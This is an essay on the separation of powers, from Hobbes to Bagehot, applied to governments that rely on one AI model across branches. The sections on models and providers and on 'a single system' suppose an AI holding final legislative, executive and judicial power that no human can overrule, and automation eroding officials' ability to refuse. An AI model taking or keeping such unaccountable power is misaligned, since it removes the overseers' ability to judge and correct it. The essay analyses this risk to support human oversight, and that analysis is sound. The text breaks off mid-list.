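# State Power Merged in a Single AI System: Separation of Powers, Checks and Accountability

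## The three powers of government and what it means to merge them

The separation of powers is the principle that one institution should make general rules, another should carry them out, and a third should decide how they apply in disputed cases. Constitutional writers have argued for it for more than three centuries, chiefly because they feared what a ruler who held all three powers could do. All constitutional democracies today have some version of it, though scholars disagree about what it requires and whether it works.

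Artificial intelligence reopens the argument over merging the three powers, because AI systems can now do some of the work of each. The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that they can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. Even absolute kings ruled through clerks, sheriffs and judges, who were different people and might not do what the king wanted. A government that relied on one AI system for all of this work would lack that variety.

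### One rule, three functions

A speed limit involves all three functions of government. A parliament performs the legislative function when it passes a law that nobody may drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour in a town. The law exists before anyone breaks it and applies to every driver, including the members who voted for it. The police perform the executive function when they put up cameras, decide which streets to watch, and fine a woman recorded driving at 68. She appeals, arguing that a bush hid the sign. A judge who neither wrote the limit nor issued the fine performs the judicial function by deciding whether the rule covers what she did.

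The police have some discretion in enforcing the law. They can let a driver off with a warning, or ignore a quiet road altogether. Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, treats such discretion as a safeguard of liberty. After a legislature makes something a crime, another branch must still decide to prosecute, so two branches must agree before the state can punish anyone. He admits that this safeguard depends on the enforcers. If they are lazy or corrupt, or do the bidding of some industry, their discretion mostly protects people who ought to be punished.

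Suppose one official holds all three powers. He sets the speed limit after seeing a car, fines the driver and hears her appeal himself. Even if he is fair, she could not have known the limit beforehand, and she has to bring her complaint to the person she is complaining about.

The functions of government are kinds of work and its branches are institutions, so the two need not match. In many countries, parliament passes only a general traffic act, and a ministry or town council sets the speed limits. Setting a limit is legislative work, whoever does it. A judge who decides what "reasonable care" means at a crossing also adds a little to the rule.

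### Separation, division and checks

People use "separation of powers" loosely for several ideas. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, lists five principles that work together in constitutional thought, and three of them matter most for the question of merged power:

- Separation of powers: the legislative, executive and judicial functions belong to different institutions.
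- Division of power: no one person, group or agency should hold too much power of any kind.
- Checks and balances: one institution must agree to another's act, or can block or undo it.

The remaining two are that laws should pass through two legislative chambers, and that a national government should share power with states or provinces.

Division of power concerns how much power anyone holds, and checks concern who can stop whom. Only separation of powers depends on what kind of work each body does. Waldron's example is the modern agency that both writes rules and decides cases. Moving power to such an agency can help divide it, and the agency can serve as a counterweight to another body, but it is an awkward case for anyone who wants the functions kept apart.

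A state can therefore separate its powers without having checks on them. Suppose that parliament makes all the laws, ministers enforce them and courts apply them, but no court can strike a law down and no president can veto one. Each function has its own institution, so the separation is complete, yet nothing checks parliament, which can make any law it likes. If it sets the speed limit at 5 kilometres an hour, the judge must uphold the fine. Waldron accepts that legislative supremacy is compatible with separation, so long as the legislators do not also prosecute and judge.

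Conversely, power can be divided and checked without a separation of powers. Two road boards could each write speed limits, collect fines and hear appeals, with neither allowed to act without the other's consent. The boards would check each other, but each would hold legislative, executive and judicial power.

Waldron also describes a weaker kind of separation, which exists only in thought. In Northern Ireland during the Troubles, the decades of political violence that ended in 1998, judges in the so-called Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without juries. Such a judge would give himself the directions he would have given a jury, then make findings of fact, and turn to the sentence only after a guilty verdict. The sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory holds every power undivided, but he too announces his laws before he punishes anyone under them, and he sets up courts to apply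 them. Waldron thinks such a ruler differs in an important way from one who simply lashes out, and he uses this point in a wider argument for governing in distinct stages. But he concedes that separation in thought is not enough, since someone who holds all the powers will find it hard to keep them separate. An AI system could follow similar stages, with one set of instructions for drafting a rule and another for hearing the appeal, but the same doubt would apply.

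### Vile's "pure doctrine"

In *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, the political scientist M.J.C. Vile (1998) set out the strictest version of the principle as a standard for assessing real theories and constitutions. It holds that a free country needs a government with three branches: a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Each branch performs only its own function, and nobody may belong to two branches at once. If these conditions are met, no single group can control the whole machinery of the state.

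Vile divides the separation of powers into separate agencies, separate functions and separate persons. In his view, the rule about persons distinguishes the doctrine's committed supporters, because the same people could run three agencies with three different functions. He describes the totalitarian state as the opposite ideal, in which every office exists but is an extension of the party.

Vile points out a weakness in the pure doctrine. The branches are supposed to restrain one another merely by existing, and none may interfere in another's work, so nobody can stop an executive that starts to issue its own laws. He calls this a "negative" approach to checking power, and he judges that the doctrine, standing alone, has never given a country an effective and stable government. His examples of the extreme form are Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 and France's of 1791. The framers of the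 US Constitution addressed the weakness by adding active checks, such as the president's veto and Congress's power to impeach and remove a president. These checks depart slightly from the pure doctrine, since a veto gives the executive a part in legislation and an impeachment trial turns the Senate into a court.

No modern state comes close to a pure separation of powers. In *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, Kavanagh examines each branch and finds that it performs all three functions. Ministers write regulations, courts make their own procedural rules and keep order in the courtroom, and legislatures punish contempt. Until 2009, Britain's most senior judges sat in the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, and defenders of the arrangement said that the judges kept their judicial and legislative roles apart by convention.

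Kavanagh would keep the principle of separation of powers but drop the idea that each branch has only one function. Each branch should instead have a distinct role that suits its composition and procedures, with checks added to that division of labour. Courts and legislatures both make law, but courts do it piecemeal and have to reason from existing law. This also seems the more useful standard for judging AI in government. Human officials in a single ministry already do some rule-making and some judging every day, so software that does both there is not constitutionally new for that reason alone. The test is whether another institution, with a different make-up, can still disagree and act on that disagreement.

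### Accountability

Separation and division settle who may use power. Accountability concerns what happens after somebody has used it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship with several parts, and all of them have to be there:

- someone who must answer for their conduct;
- someone to answer to, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office;
- an explanation, which the listener can question;
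- a judgment on the conduct;
- a possible consequence.

In the speeding case, the police must answer to the court. An officer explains how the camera works, and the judge asks when anyone last tested it and then rules. One possible consequence is that the driver does not have to pay the fine.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that a consequence be possible, and it need not be a formal penalty. Édith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption. Bovens also counts the collapse of her public image and career as a consequence. The listener does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, can often only publish a finding, and parliament must then press the minister.

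Publishing information is not enough for accountability in this sense. If the police put every camera reading online but no particular body had the job of questioning them about it, Bovens would call the result transparency rather than accountability. Likewise, an AI system that clearly explained each decision would supply only one part of the relationship. It may also be impossible to identify the person who must answer for a decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on autonomous systems, describes one such risk for government departments, that an AI agent could raise a debt or cancel a licence without a proper basis in the statute and nobody could show that any officer made the decision.

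### Models, copies and providers

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A company sets these numbers by training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts them using huge amounts of text and other data. The result is a file that can be copied and run in many places at once.

A government might run thousands of copies of one model at once, with one summarising a bill, another sorting tax returns and another preparing notes for a judge. The copies have different instructions and documents, and they share no memory unless someone connects them, so they will not always give the same answer. But they all have the same internal numbers, called weights, so a mistake that comes from the weights is likely to appear in every copy. This is called correlated error, which means that two decision-makers go wrong in the same cases,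 so one fails to catch the other's mistakes.

The provider is the company that trains the model and supplies it to a government, as Anthropic does with Claude. A provider can revise the model, limit what customers may do with it, or stop supplying it.

### What "a single system" can mean

A single system is one model, or many copies of one model, doing the work of more than one branch of government. That description fits three quite different situations, and arguments about AI and tyranny often go wrong because people have different situations in mind.

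One possibility is that a human leader directs an AI that runs the executive, while parliament and the courts continue to function. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) outlines how this could happen in the United States. A model would learn the president's preferences from speeches, orders and posts, then screen memos and recommendations across a workforce of nearly three million. It could also supply a presidential view on matters the president has never thought about. Believers in the unitary executive theory hold that the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, but they have never had the practical means to achieve that control. Because executive agencies already write regulations and decide individual claims, an AI that ran them would do legislative and judicial work as well as executive work.

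The arrangement could satisfy Vile's pure doctrine about as well as the present one does, since it would still have three branches, each with different people at the top. But it endangers an informal check, the ability of officials and soldiers to stall or refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how police and armies can decline an order, and how automation would weaken that restraint.

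In another situation, humans still head all the branches, but every branch relies on the same model. There is a precedent for offering one model to all of them. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to the federal executive, legislature and judiciary for $1 (GSA, 2025). FedScoop reported that by August 2026 millions of federal employees had been using Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini under deals of this type. With three providers, this falls well short of a single system, and legislators still vote and judges still sign their rulings.

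A judge who relies on the same model as a ministry may miss the ministry's mistake, which endangers the court's role as an independent check. Kolt expects something similar for the law as a whole, which could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents become involved in it. Relying on the same provider also gives the branches a shared point of failure. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that the agreement covering all three branches had ended in light of that order. A federal court paused the order a month later, and GSA (2026) restored the earlier arrangements. The executive's dispute with a company had cut off an offer that extended to Congress and the courts, although a court could still intervene.

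Lastly, an AI could itself hold final legislative, executive and judicial authority, though no state has such an AI ruler. It would set the limit at 50, record the car at 68 and reject the appeal, and no human could overrule it. This threatens accountability, because nobody outside the system could judge its conduct and impose a consequence. *Law at the Speed of AI* questions whether a constitution that assumes human office-holders permits a government to delegate its core functions to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight.

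A country could gradually merge its three powers in a single AI system without deciding to. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, a government finds it hard to return the work to people, because it has lost the skills and already spent the money. Ministers and judges might then keep their titles but sign whatever the shared model produced. To distinguish such a state from one that merely uses a lot of AI, one would have to ask whether a judge who disagreed with the model could still work out a different answer, and whether officials would act on it.

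## The founding arguments for dividing power, 1651 to 1788

England was in civil war for much of the 1640s, and in 1649 Parliament's side executed the king. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued that the English would never have split into opposing armies if most of them had not come to believe, mistakenly, that the King, the House of Lords and the House of Commons each held a share of supreme power. Later advocates of dividing power had to answer this argument.

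### The case for undivided power

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. Nobody can settle their disputes, so each must protect himself by his own strength, a condition Hobbes calls war. They escape it by agreeing with one another to accept the decisions of a single sovereign. Hobbes allows the sovereign to be one man or an assembly, as long as supreme power is not divided.

Hobbes lists the powers a sovereign needs, among them making the laws of property, judging disputes, commanding the army, raising money and choosing ministers. He argues that these powers are useless apart. A sovereign who gives away the army can still hear cases but cannot enforce his judgments. If he keeps the army but gives away the power to raise money, he cannot pay his soldiers.

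In a later chapter, on what makes states fall apart, Hobbes criticizes governments in which an assembly controls taxation, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He describes this arrangement, which others called mixed monarchy, as three factions, and compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side. He thinks such a state sometimes fails to pass good laws because the factions cannot agree, but more often runs out of money. He also blames divided power for the civil wars that ended the Roman republic, since neither the Senate nor the people claimed the whole power.

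He also has an argument that does not depend on history. If the sovereign must obey the law, somebody has to judge whether he has obeyed it and punish him if he has not. But whoever can do that is the real sovereign, and the same question arises about him. Either there is always another judge above the last, or there is someone who answers to nobody.

Hobbes knew the objection that the subjects of an unlimited ruler are at the mercy of his passions. He replied that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He added that a ruler gains little by weakening his subjects, because his own strength depends on theirs. This dependence might stop a ruler from ruining the whole country, but it doesn't protect a single subject or a small minority, whom he can ruin without losing much strength. The comparison with civil war justifies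 absolute rule only if a country has to choose between the two. Charles I had governed for eleven years without a Parliament before the crisis that led to the English Civil War, so one could as easily blame the war on his attempt to rule alone.

### Lawmakers who enforce their own laws

John Locke, too, wanted to get people out of a condition in which nobody could settle their disputes. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) called this condition the state of nature and held that people remain in it as long as they have no common judge to appeal to. But a subject wronged by an absolute king has no such judge, so he is still in the state of nature in relation to the king.

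Hobbes had also noticed that if a king and his subjects disagreed about whether he had broken a bargain with them, no judge could settle the dispute and they would be back to fighting. He concluded that no such bargain can bind a king, while Locke concluded that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government.

Locke's argument for separating lawmaking from enforcement is narrower and still one of the best. He wanted large assemblies to make the laws, and their members then to go home and live under them. This gives the members a selfish reason to pass tolerable laws, but only if they cannot control how the laws are applied. Locke thought it "too great a temptation to human frailty" for the same people to make the laws and execute them, because they could exempt themselves and shape both the making and the enforcement of the law to their own advantage.

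Members of parliament who drive to work have a good reason not to set the speed limit at 5 kilometres an hour. If they also ran the traffic police, they could set it at 5, ignore their own speeding and collect fines from everyone else.

Hobbes argued that a sovereign is never really subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Locke's legislators can also repeal laws, but repealing a law frees everyone from it. Locke wants to prevent lawmakers from exempting themselves from laws that still bind everyone else.

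Locke also gives a practical reason for separating the legislative and executive powers. An assembly can make a law quickly, but the law needs constant enforcement, so there must be a power "always in being" to enforce it. He says this is how the two powers often come to be separated. He presents this as a matter of convenience, which would not by itself forbid a king from holding both powers.

Waldron rates the argument about exemption highly because it concerns separating functions, not only dispersing power. He also lists its weaknesses. A fanatical legislator may be willing to suffer under his own oppressive law. Others can write laws that single people out by race or sex, so that the lawmakers never bear the burden. Legislators can also collude with officials of their own party, which undoes the separation even though different people still hold the two offices. Separation is therefore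 necessary but not sufficient for Locke's safeguard to work.

Locke did not propose three separate branches. He described a "federative" power over war, peace and treaties, but wanted it in the same hands as the executive, because he thought a state whose armed force answers to two commanders invites "disorder and ruin". This reasoning is close to Hobbes's. Locke also gave the courts no branch of their own. In his account, the common judge who takes people out of the state of nature is the legislature or the magistrates it appoints.

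### The danger in each combination

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu (1748) treated judging as a separate power, alongside the legislative and executive, and asked what happens when any two of the three are combined. He started from what he called constant experience, that everyone who has power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go. He concluded that a constitution must be arranged so that power checks power.

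His idea of liberty matters here. Political liberty, for Montesquieu, is the peace of mind that comes from each person's belief that he is safe. A government can therefore destroy liberty before it has hurt anyone, merely by giving people good reason to be afraid. His argument about each combination is an argument about what people would have to fear:

- If one person or body holds the legislative and executive powers, people may fear that it will make tyrannical laws in order to carry them out tyrannically.
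- If the legislative and judicial powers are joined, the judge is also the legislator, and has arbitrary control over life and liberty.
- If the executive and judicial powers are joined, the judge may behave with violence and oppression.
- If all three are joined, there is "an end of everything", and he says that this holds whether the body is one man, the nobles or the people.

Montesquieu's executive power differs slightly from the modern one. He first defines it as the power to make war and peace, exchange ambassadors and guard against invasion. *The Founders' Constitution*, a University of Chicago Press collection, points out that this is close to Locke's federative power. Later in the same chapter, Montesquieu also uses the term for carrying out public decisions at home.

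Montesquieu's example of all three powers in one person is the Ottoman Sultan, whose subjects "groan under the most dreadful oppression". Most European kings held only two of the powers and left judging to their subjects, and he thought their governments moderate for that reason. He most wanted to keep the power to judge away from rulers. His view of these kingdoms is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no liberty where one person both makes and executes the laws. He seems to mean that they were tolerable without being fully free.

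Montesquieu was more interested in the Italian republics than in Turkey because they had no king. He thought their people had less liberty than the subjects of European monarchs. The same magistrates made the laws and executed them, so they could give themselves whatever power they chose. They could plunder the whole state by a general decision and, as judges, ruin any citizen by a decision in a single case. In Venice the government relied on state inquisitors and on a carved lion's mouth into which anyone could drop a written accusation.

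In Venice, one council made the laws, another held the executive power and a third judged. Montesquieu concedes that this softened the system a little, since the tribunals moderated one another and the nobles did not always want the same thing. But the members of all three came from one class of nobles, so the three bodies amounted to "almost one and the same power". A state could therefore have separate institutions and still have merged its powers, if the same sort of people sat in all of them.

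A story from early Rome shows how a free people might merge the powers deliberately. The common people wanted fixed laws so that judgments would not depend on the whim of magistrates, and Rome appointed ten men, the decemvirs, to write them. Because the common people and the patricians were so hard to reconcile, the ten received extraordinary powers, and the appointment of all other magistrates stopped while they worked. They soon held all legislative, executive and judicial power, and used it as cruelly as the last of the kings. Only a popular revolt ended their rule. The story comes from ancient historians and contains a good deal of legend, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

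Montesquieu's remedy was the English constitution as he described it. The king could reject laws but not make them. Parliament had to vote taxes every year, since a king with permanent revenue would no longer need it. It could investigate how ministers had carried out the laws and punish them, but it could not try the king. Juries drawn from the people would judge cases and then disperse, so that people would "fear the office, but not the magistrate".

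Hobbes worried that a government with divided powers would never get anything done. Montesquieu addresses this worry in two sentences. He admits that the three powers ought to bring one another to a standstill, but argues that because human affairs have to move, the powers will be forced to move together. He does not say what would force them. He also did not check whether the English were as free as their constitution implied, since it was enough for him that their laws established liberty, "and I inquire no further".

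### Is the argument circular?

Waldron thinks readers have been far too kind to Montesquieu's argument. Montesquieu says repeatedly that tyranny follows when the powers are joined, but hardly ever says why. When he writes that a judge with legislative power would be arbitrary because "the judge would be then the legislator", he appears to be saying that joining the powers is bad because it joins them. He also rejects an executive made up of legislators because the two powers would be united. Montesquieu fears that a lawmaker with executive power will make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically, but Waldron asks why tyrannical execution should be any more likely when the lawmaker executes the laws.

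Waldron finds two things worth saving in Montesquieu. The first is Locke's point about exemption, which would fill the gap if "tyrannical" execution means enforcing a law against everyone except the people who made it, though Waldron admits that this reads a lot into Montesquieu. The second comes from an earlier part of the book, where Montesquieu replies to Frenchmen who were tired of their country's endless legal procedures and admired the speed of Turkish justice. He describes a pasha who hears that two people have a dispute, has them both beaten as he pleases and sends them home. On Waldron's reading, the trouble is partly that the pasha does not notice a difference between making a rule, judging a case and punishing someone. Montesquieu raises a related worry about kings who act as judges. If such a king lets a prisoner go, nobody can tell whether he has found the man innocent or pardoned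 him.

The chapter on England may contain more of an argument than Waldron allows. Montesquieu says there that judgments must follow the letter of the law, because if they were only the judge's private opinion, people would not know exactly what their obligations were. A judge who can also change the law can decide a case first and then make a rule to fit the decision, so nobody can be sure in advance of being safe, and being sure of one's safety is what Montesquieu means by liberty. On this reading, his remark about the judge being the legislator makes a real argument but leaves out this step.

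The passage on the Italian republics can be defended in a similar way. Waldron reads it as simple addition, in which lawmakers plunder, executives plunder, and a body that is both plunders twice as much. But Montesquieu also says that these magistrates held, as executors, all the power they had given themselves as legislators. The law normally limits an official's powers, but an official who also writes the law can extend those limits whenever he reaches them, a danger that neither power poses alone.

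### Elected tyrants and permitted overlaps

Forty years later, opponents of the proposed American constitution invoked Montesquieu against it, complaining that the president's veto and the Senate's impeachment trials mixed the branches together. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay answered them in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging the people of New York to ratify the constitution.

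In *The Federalist 47*, James Madison (1788) fully accepted the opponents' principle. He called putting all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person, a few or many held them, and whether the holders had inherited power, seized it or been elected. Waldron complains, with some justice, that Madison follows Montesquieu in asserting this instead of arguing for it.

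The next essay, *The Federalist 48*, gives a reason why elections do not help. In it, Madison quotes Thomas Jefferson, who had been governor of Virginia and had watched its elected assembly take over the rest of the government. "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one," Jefferson wrote, and he told anyone who doubted it to look at Venice. Virginians had chosen the 173 themselves, but Jefferson wrote that "an elective despotism" was not what they had fought for. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but the governor and the judges depended on the assembly for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. If they objected to a decision, the assembly could turn it into a statute, which they then had to obey. The assembly had decided cases that belonged in the courts and had come to direct the governor routinely.

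Madison still had to defend the overlaps between branches in the new constitution, and he did so by pointing to Britain, the country Montesquieu had praised. The British king could veto laws, made treaties and appointed the judges, while the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Since Montesquieu had called this constitution the model of liberty, Madison reasoned, he could hardly have wanted the branches to be completely separate. Madison concluded that the principle forbids the people who hold the whole power of one branch from also holding the whole power of another, because freedom is then lost. The British king did not hold the whole legislative power, since he could block a law but could not make one by himself.

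Madison found more evidence in the American states. Maryland's constitution called for the powers to be "forever separate and distinct", yet its legislature chose the governor and the governor appointed the judges. New Jersey's governor was also a judge on the highest court and presided over one house of the legislature. No state had kept the branches wholly apart. Madison thought some states had gone too far in mixing powers, but he argued that Americans had never taken the principle of separation to rule out every mixture.

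Madison's test is hard to apply. A president who issues thousands of detailed regulations does not hold the whole legislative power, but has much more of it than one who only vetoes bills, and Madison does not specify where between them the danger starts.

### Why written limits fail

Most of the states had relied on constitutions that described exactly what each branch could do, and Madison thought this had failed. He called such limits "parchment barriers" because nothing beyond the document enforced them. Power is "of an encroaching nature", he argued, so a branch that wanted to exceed its written limits would do so.

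Pennsylvania had tested the idea most thoroughly. Its constitution of 1776, which Vile cites as an extreme case of pure separation, set up a council of censors to report on whether the branches had stayed within their powers. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated the constitution many times. It had passed laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. A written limit and an official body to investigate breaches had not been enough to stop the legislature from exceeding its powers.

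Madison is careful with this evidence. He grants that the War of Independence explained some of the breaches, and that the executive had committed plenty of its own, many of them during the war or with the legislature's approval. Still, he chose just two states to prove a general rule, and his source for Virginia was a former governor, who could be expected to resent the assembly.

Madison thought the legislature was the branch to watch in a republic. He wrote that Americans had been so afraid of kings that they had forgotten an elected assembly could also gather all power to itself. The legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can disguise an encroachment as ordinary lawmaking. It alone can tax, and it has great influence over the pay of everyone in the other branches. An executive or a court that tried to seize power would be easier to catch, because the limits on their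 powers are clearer. If another branch came to have the vaguest powers and the most control over other people's money, his argument would apply to that branch instead.

### A will, a means and a motive

If paper cannot hold the branches apart, something else has to. Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, proposes to use the people who work in them. (Hamilton also claimed to have written this essay, but historians generally credit Madison.)

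Madison argues that each branch must first have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Followed strictly, this rule would have voters elect everyone, including judges, through entirely separate channels. Madison makes an exception for judges because they need special qualifications that voters may not be well placed to assess, and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them. He allows no exception on pay, since a president or judge whose salary depended on the legislature would be independent in name only.

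Independence alone would leave three branches that could ignore one another. Those who run each branch also need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives", to resist the others. A veto is a means. The motive is ambition:

> Ambition must be made to counteract ambition.

Madison wants to tie the interests of the person to the powers of the office. If Congress passed a bill taking away the president's power to appoint ambassadors, a president who cared nothing for constitutional theory but enjoyed being important would still veto it, because it would make him less important. The public would benefit from this check on Congress even though he acted only out of self-interest.

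He admits that this is not a flattering view of people. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he writes, and if angels governed, the government would need no controls. Since neither is true, a constitution has to give the government enough power to control the people and then make it control itself. Elections are the main safeguard, but he thinks experience has shown that they need "auxiliary precautions", including rivalry between office-holders.

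Because the legislature is the strongest branch, Madison would split it into two houses, chosen in different ways and with as little in common as possible. The executive is weaker and needs support. He doubts the obvious remedy, an absolute veto, because a president might not dare to use it in ordinary times and might use it treacherously in a crisis. He suggests instead linking the president with the weaker house of the legislature, so that its members have some reason to defend the presidency. The United States adds another layer by dividing power between the national government and the states before each divides its own share.

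Divided power could still fail if a majority with a common interest won both houses and the presidency and used them against everyone else. Madison saw two ways to protect a minority. One was to set up a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. He thought this a poor protection because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn on both groups. Hobbes's sovereign is a power of that kind, and Madison's objection is that nothing makes it keep the peace fairly. The other way, which he preferred, was to have a country so large, with so many interests and religious sects, that a majority could seldom unite around an unjust purpose.

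The essay proposes a design that Madison had no way of testing. Its weak point is the motive it relies on, since a senator may care more about his party or his next election than about the Senate's powers. Two modern legal scholars, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, have criticized the scheme, and Waldron calls their critique "devastating".

### Courts without force or money

Judges are the hardest branch to fit into this scheme, since they command no one and cannot raise money. Alexander Hamilton (1788) based his argument in *The Federalist 78* on this weakness. The executive "holds the sword" and the legislature controls the purse. Courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they need the executive even to carry out their rulings. The judge in the speeding case can cancel the driver's fine, but if the police collect it anyway, he has no officers to stop them.

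Hobbes had also seen that courts have no force of their own, and thought it showed that judging must stay with whoever commands the army. Hamilton drew the opposite lesson. He argued that people have little to fear from courts that stand alone, because they are so weak, but everything to fear if the courts join one of the other branches, since their judgments would then have force behind them. He added that a court that depends on the president or the legislature has in effect joined that branch, "notwithstanding a nominal and apparent separation".

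Hamilton's remedy was to let judges keep their posts for life, as long as they behaved well. With fixed terms, they would try to please whoever could reappoint them, whether that was the president, the legislature or the voters. He also argued that judges need years of study to learn a great mass of precedents, and that few people who had done that work would give up a good legal practice for a temporary job.

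Hamilton argued that the courts, though weak, can check a legislature by refusing to apply laws that conflict with the constitution. The people made the constitution, and the legislature is only their agent, so it has no authority to go beyond the constitution's limits. Courts often have to choose between two conflicting laws, and when one of them is the constitution, they should follow it. Hamilton says this does not make judges superior to legislators, because the people are above both. He also expected this power to influence laws before they pass, since legislators who know that a court may refuse to apply an unjust law have a reason to moderate it.

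This also answers Hobbes's argument about an endless chain of judges. The chain ends with the people, who can change the constitution by a formal act but do not govern from day to day. Hobbes would not have accepted this answer. He thought a crowd could act as one only through a representative, so whoever spoke for "the people" would be the sovereign.

Hamilton quickly dismisses the fear that judges will follow their own wishes and call them the constitution. He replies that judges could do the same with any ordinary statute, so the objection would prove that there should be no separate judges at all. This comparison is too quick, because a misreading of the constitution is much harder to correct. If a court misreads a statute, the legislature can pass a clearer one. If it misreads the constitution, the remedy is usually to amend the constitution or wait for new judges.

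Madison expects a president to resist because he wants to keep his power. Hamilton's reasons for expecting a judge to resist have little to do with ambition. Nobody can punish the judge for resisting, and he has the learning and integrity to see what the law requires.

### What the mechanism needs

Together, the four essays describe one mechanism in which each branch can stop the others and has some reason to do so. It depends on at least nine conditions, several of which rest on human ambition. Whether those would hold for a non-human ruler is an open question.

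1. No person or body holds the whole of two powers. A part in another branch's work, such as a veto, does no harm. This does not assume ambition.
2. Each branch has a will of its own, because its members owe their posts as little as possible to the other branches. This does not assume ambition, only that people tend to favour whoever appointed them.
3. No branch can threaten the pay of another's members, or the tenure of judges. This assumes that people fear losing their living, which is a different thing from ambition.
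4. Each branch has a legal means of resisting, such as rejecting a bill or refusing to apply an unconstitutional law. This does not assume ambition.
5. The people in each branch want to defend its powers, because their own importance depends on them. This assumes ambition, and Madison's scheme leans on it more than on anything else.
6. The defences match the danger, so the constitution divides the strongest branch and strengthens the weaker ones. This assumes ambition in the attackers, since a branch that never tried to expand would need no such treatment.
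7. Officials carry out court rulings that they dislike. This does not assume ambition, and Hamilton offers no device to guarantee it.
8. Voters can remove the people who govern them. This assumes ambition, because the threat works only on someone who wants to stay in office.
9. Society contains so many different interests that no one group is likely to capture every branch. This does not assume ambition, but it does assume that people in different positions will want different things.

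## What happened when powers were merged, 1867 to 2024

Few governments have met all of Madison's conditions. Britain merged two of the three powers and stayed free, and American agencies have merged all three on a small scale for generations. Germany merged all three at the top of the state under Hitler. Each kind of merger takes away something different, so a fair comparison has to start with those losses.

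### Six rules and what each protects

Sunstein breaks the separation of powers into six rules, since each of the three branches has to stay out of the work of the other two. He defends each rule separately, but for four of them he also describes circumstances in which a country might do better to break it.

| Rule | What a country loses by breaking it | When breaking it might help |
|---|---|---|
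| The legislature may not execute the laws | A second decision, by different people, on whether to prosecute | The enforcers are lazy or corrupt, or serve a private interest |
| The legislature may not judge | A judge with a judge's habits, who did not vote for the law | Legislators respect the constitution and judges pursue their own policies |
| The executive may not judge | A judge who is not ruling on his own acts | Officials interpret the law honestly and judges do it badly |
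| The executive may not legislate | The need for an assembly's permission before the government acts | The assembly is deadlocked, or the problems are too complex for it |
| The courts may not legislate | Lawmakers who answer to voters and can gather wide evidence | None given |
| The courts may not execute the laws | Prosecutors and regulators who answer to elected leaders and know the subject | None given |

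Sunstein thinks the ban on lawmaking by the executive would be a strong candidate if he could keep only one of these. His main example is the 1952 Supreme Court decision that stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Needing permission from Congress protects people from an executive that wants to go after them on its own. It also guards against group polarization, in which like-minded people talk one another into extreme positions, because the executive must persuade people outside its own circle.

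The case against letting the executive judge is simpler, because an agency has a strong incentive to find its own regulation lawful when someone challenges it. Sunstein qualifies this, since many disputes are about the meaning of a word like "diagnosis", and neither reading may favour the agency.

Sunstein concedes that none of the six rules is a logical truth. Each rests on an empirical judgment about how institutions are likely to behave, and that judgment could be wrong in some time or place. In his book *Separations of Power*, Sunstein (2026) repeats this concession but doubts that any such time or place exists. Gargarella (2026), in *Separation of Powers*, a commentary on the book, complains that Sunstein never justifies dividing the subject into six. That seems fair, though the list still helps to show that "merging powers" can mean very different things.

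A bigger gap is that the earlier article does not discuss parliamentary systems, as Sunstein admits in a footnote. Much of the democratic world uses these systems, in which the leaders of the executive normally sit in the legislature and control its business.

### Parliamentary government

In *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of *The English Constitution*, Walter Bagehot (1867) wrote that the British system worked because of the "nearly complete fusion" of the legislative and executive powers. He thought it was a mistake to describe Britain as a model of divided power, as Montesquieu and Madison had both done. Montesquieu was perhaps less wrong about his own day, since Bagehot says that the Crown still had a real choice of ministers a century earlier.

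In the system Bagehot describes, voters elect the House of Commons, and the leader of its strongest party becomes prime minister. The prime minister chooses colleagues, mostly from Parliament, to form a cabinet, which is in effect a committee of the legislature that runs the executive. The Commons can remove the cabinet, but the cabinet, unlike an ordinary committee, can also dissolve the assembly that chose it and call an election.

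Bagehot thought that separating executive and legislative power made government worse. Spending changes every year, so the people who run the departments constantly need new tax laws. If other people make those laws, the two groups will quarrel. In Washington, the Treasury secretary could not go to Congress and propose a tax, but had to work through a friendly committee chairman. If the money then ran short, the secretary could blame the chairman, the chairman his committee, and the committee the whole assembly. Bagehot asked whom the voters were supposed to punish. This accountability argument favours merging the powers, because a government that controls both the law and its execution has no one else to blame.

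He also thought a fused government was easier to replace. When the Crimean War was going badly, Britain replaced Lord Aberdeen's cabinet and put in a more warlike prime minister, whereas Americans had to keep their president until his term ended.

Several checks survive the fusion:

- **Dismissal.** The Commons can vote a government out. Voters chose the Parliament of 1857 largely to support Lord Palmerston, and it removed him within two years.
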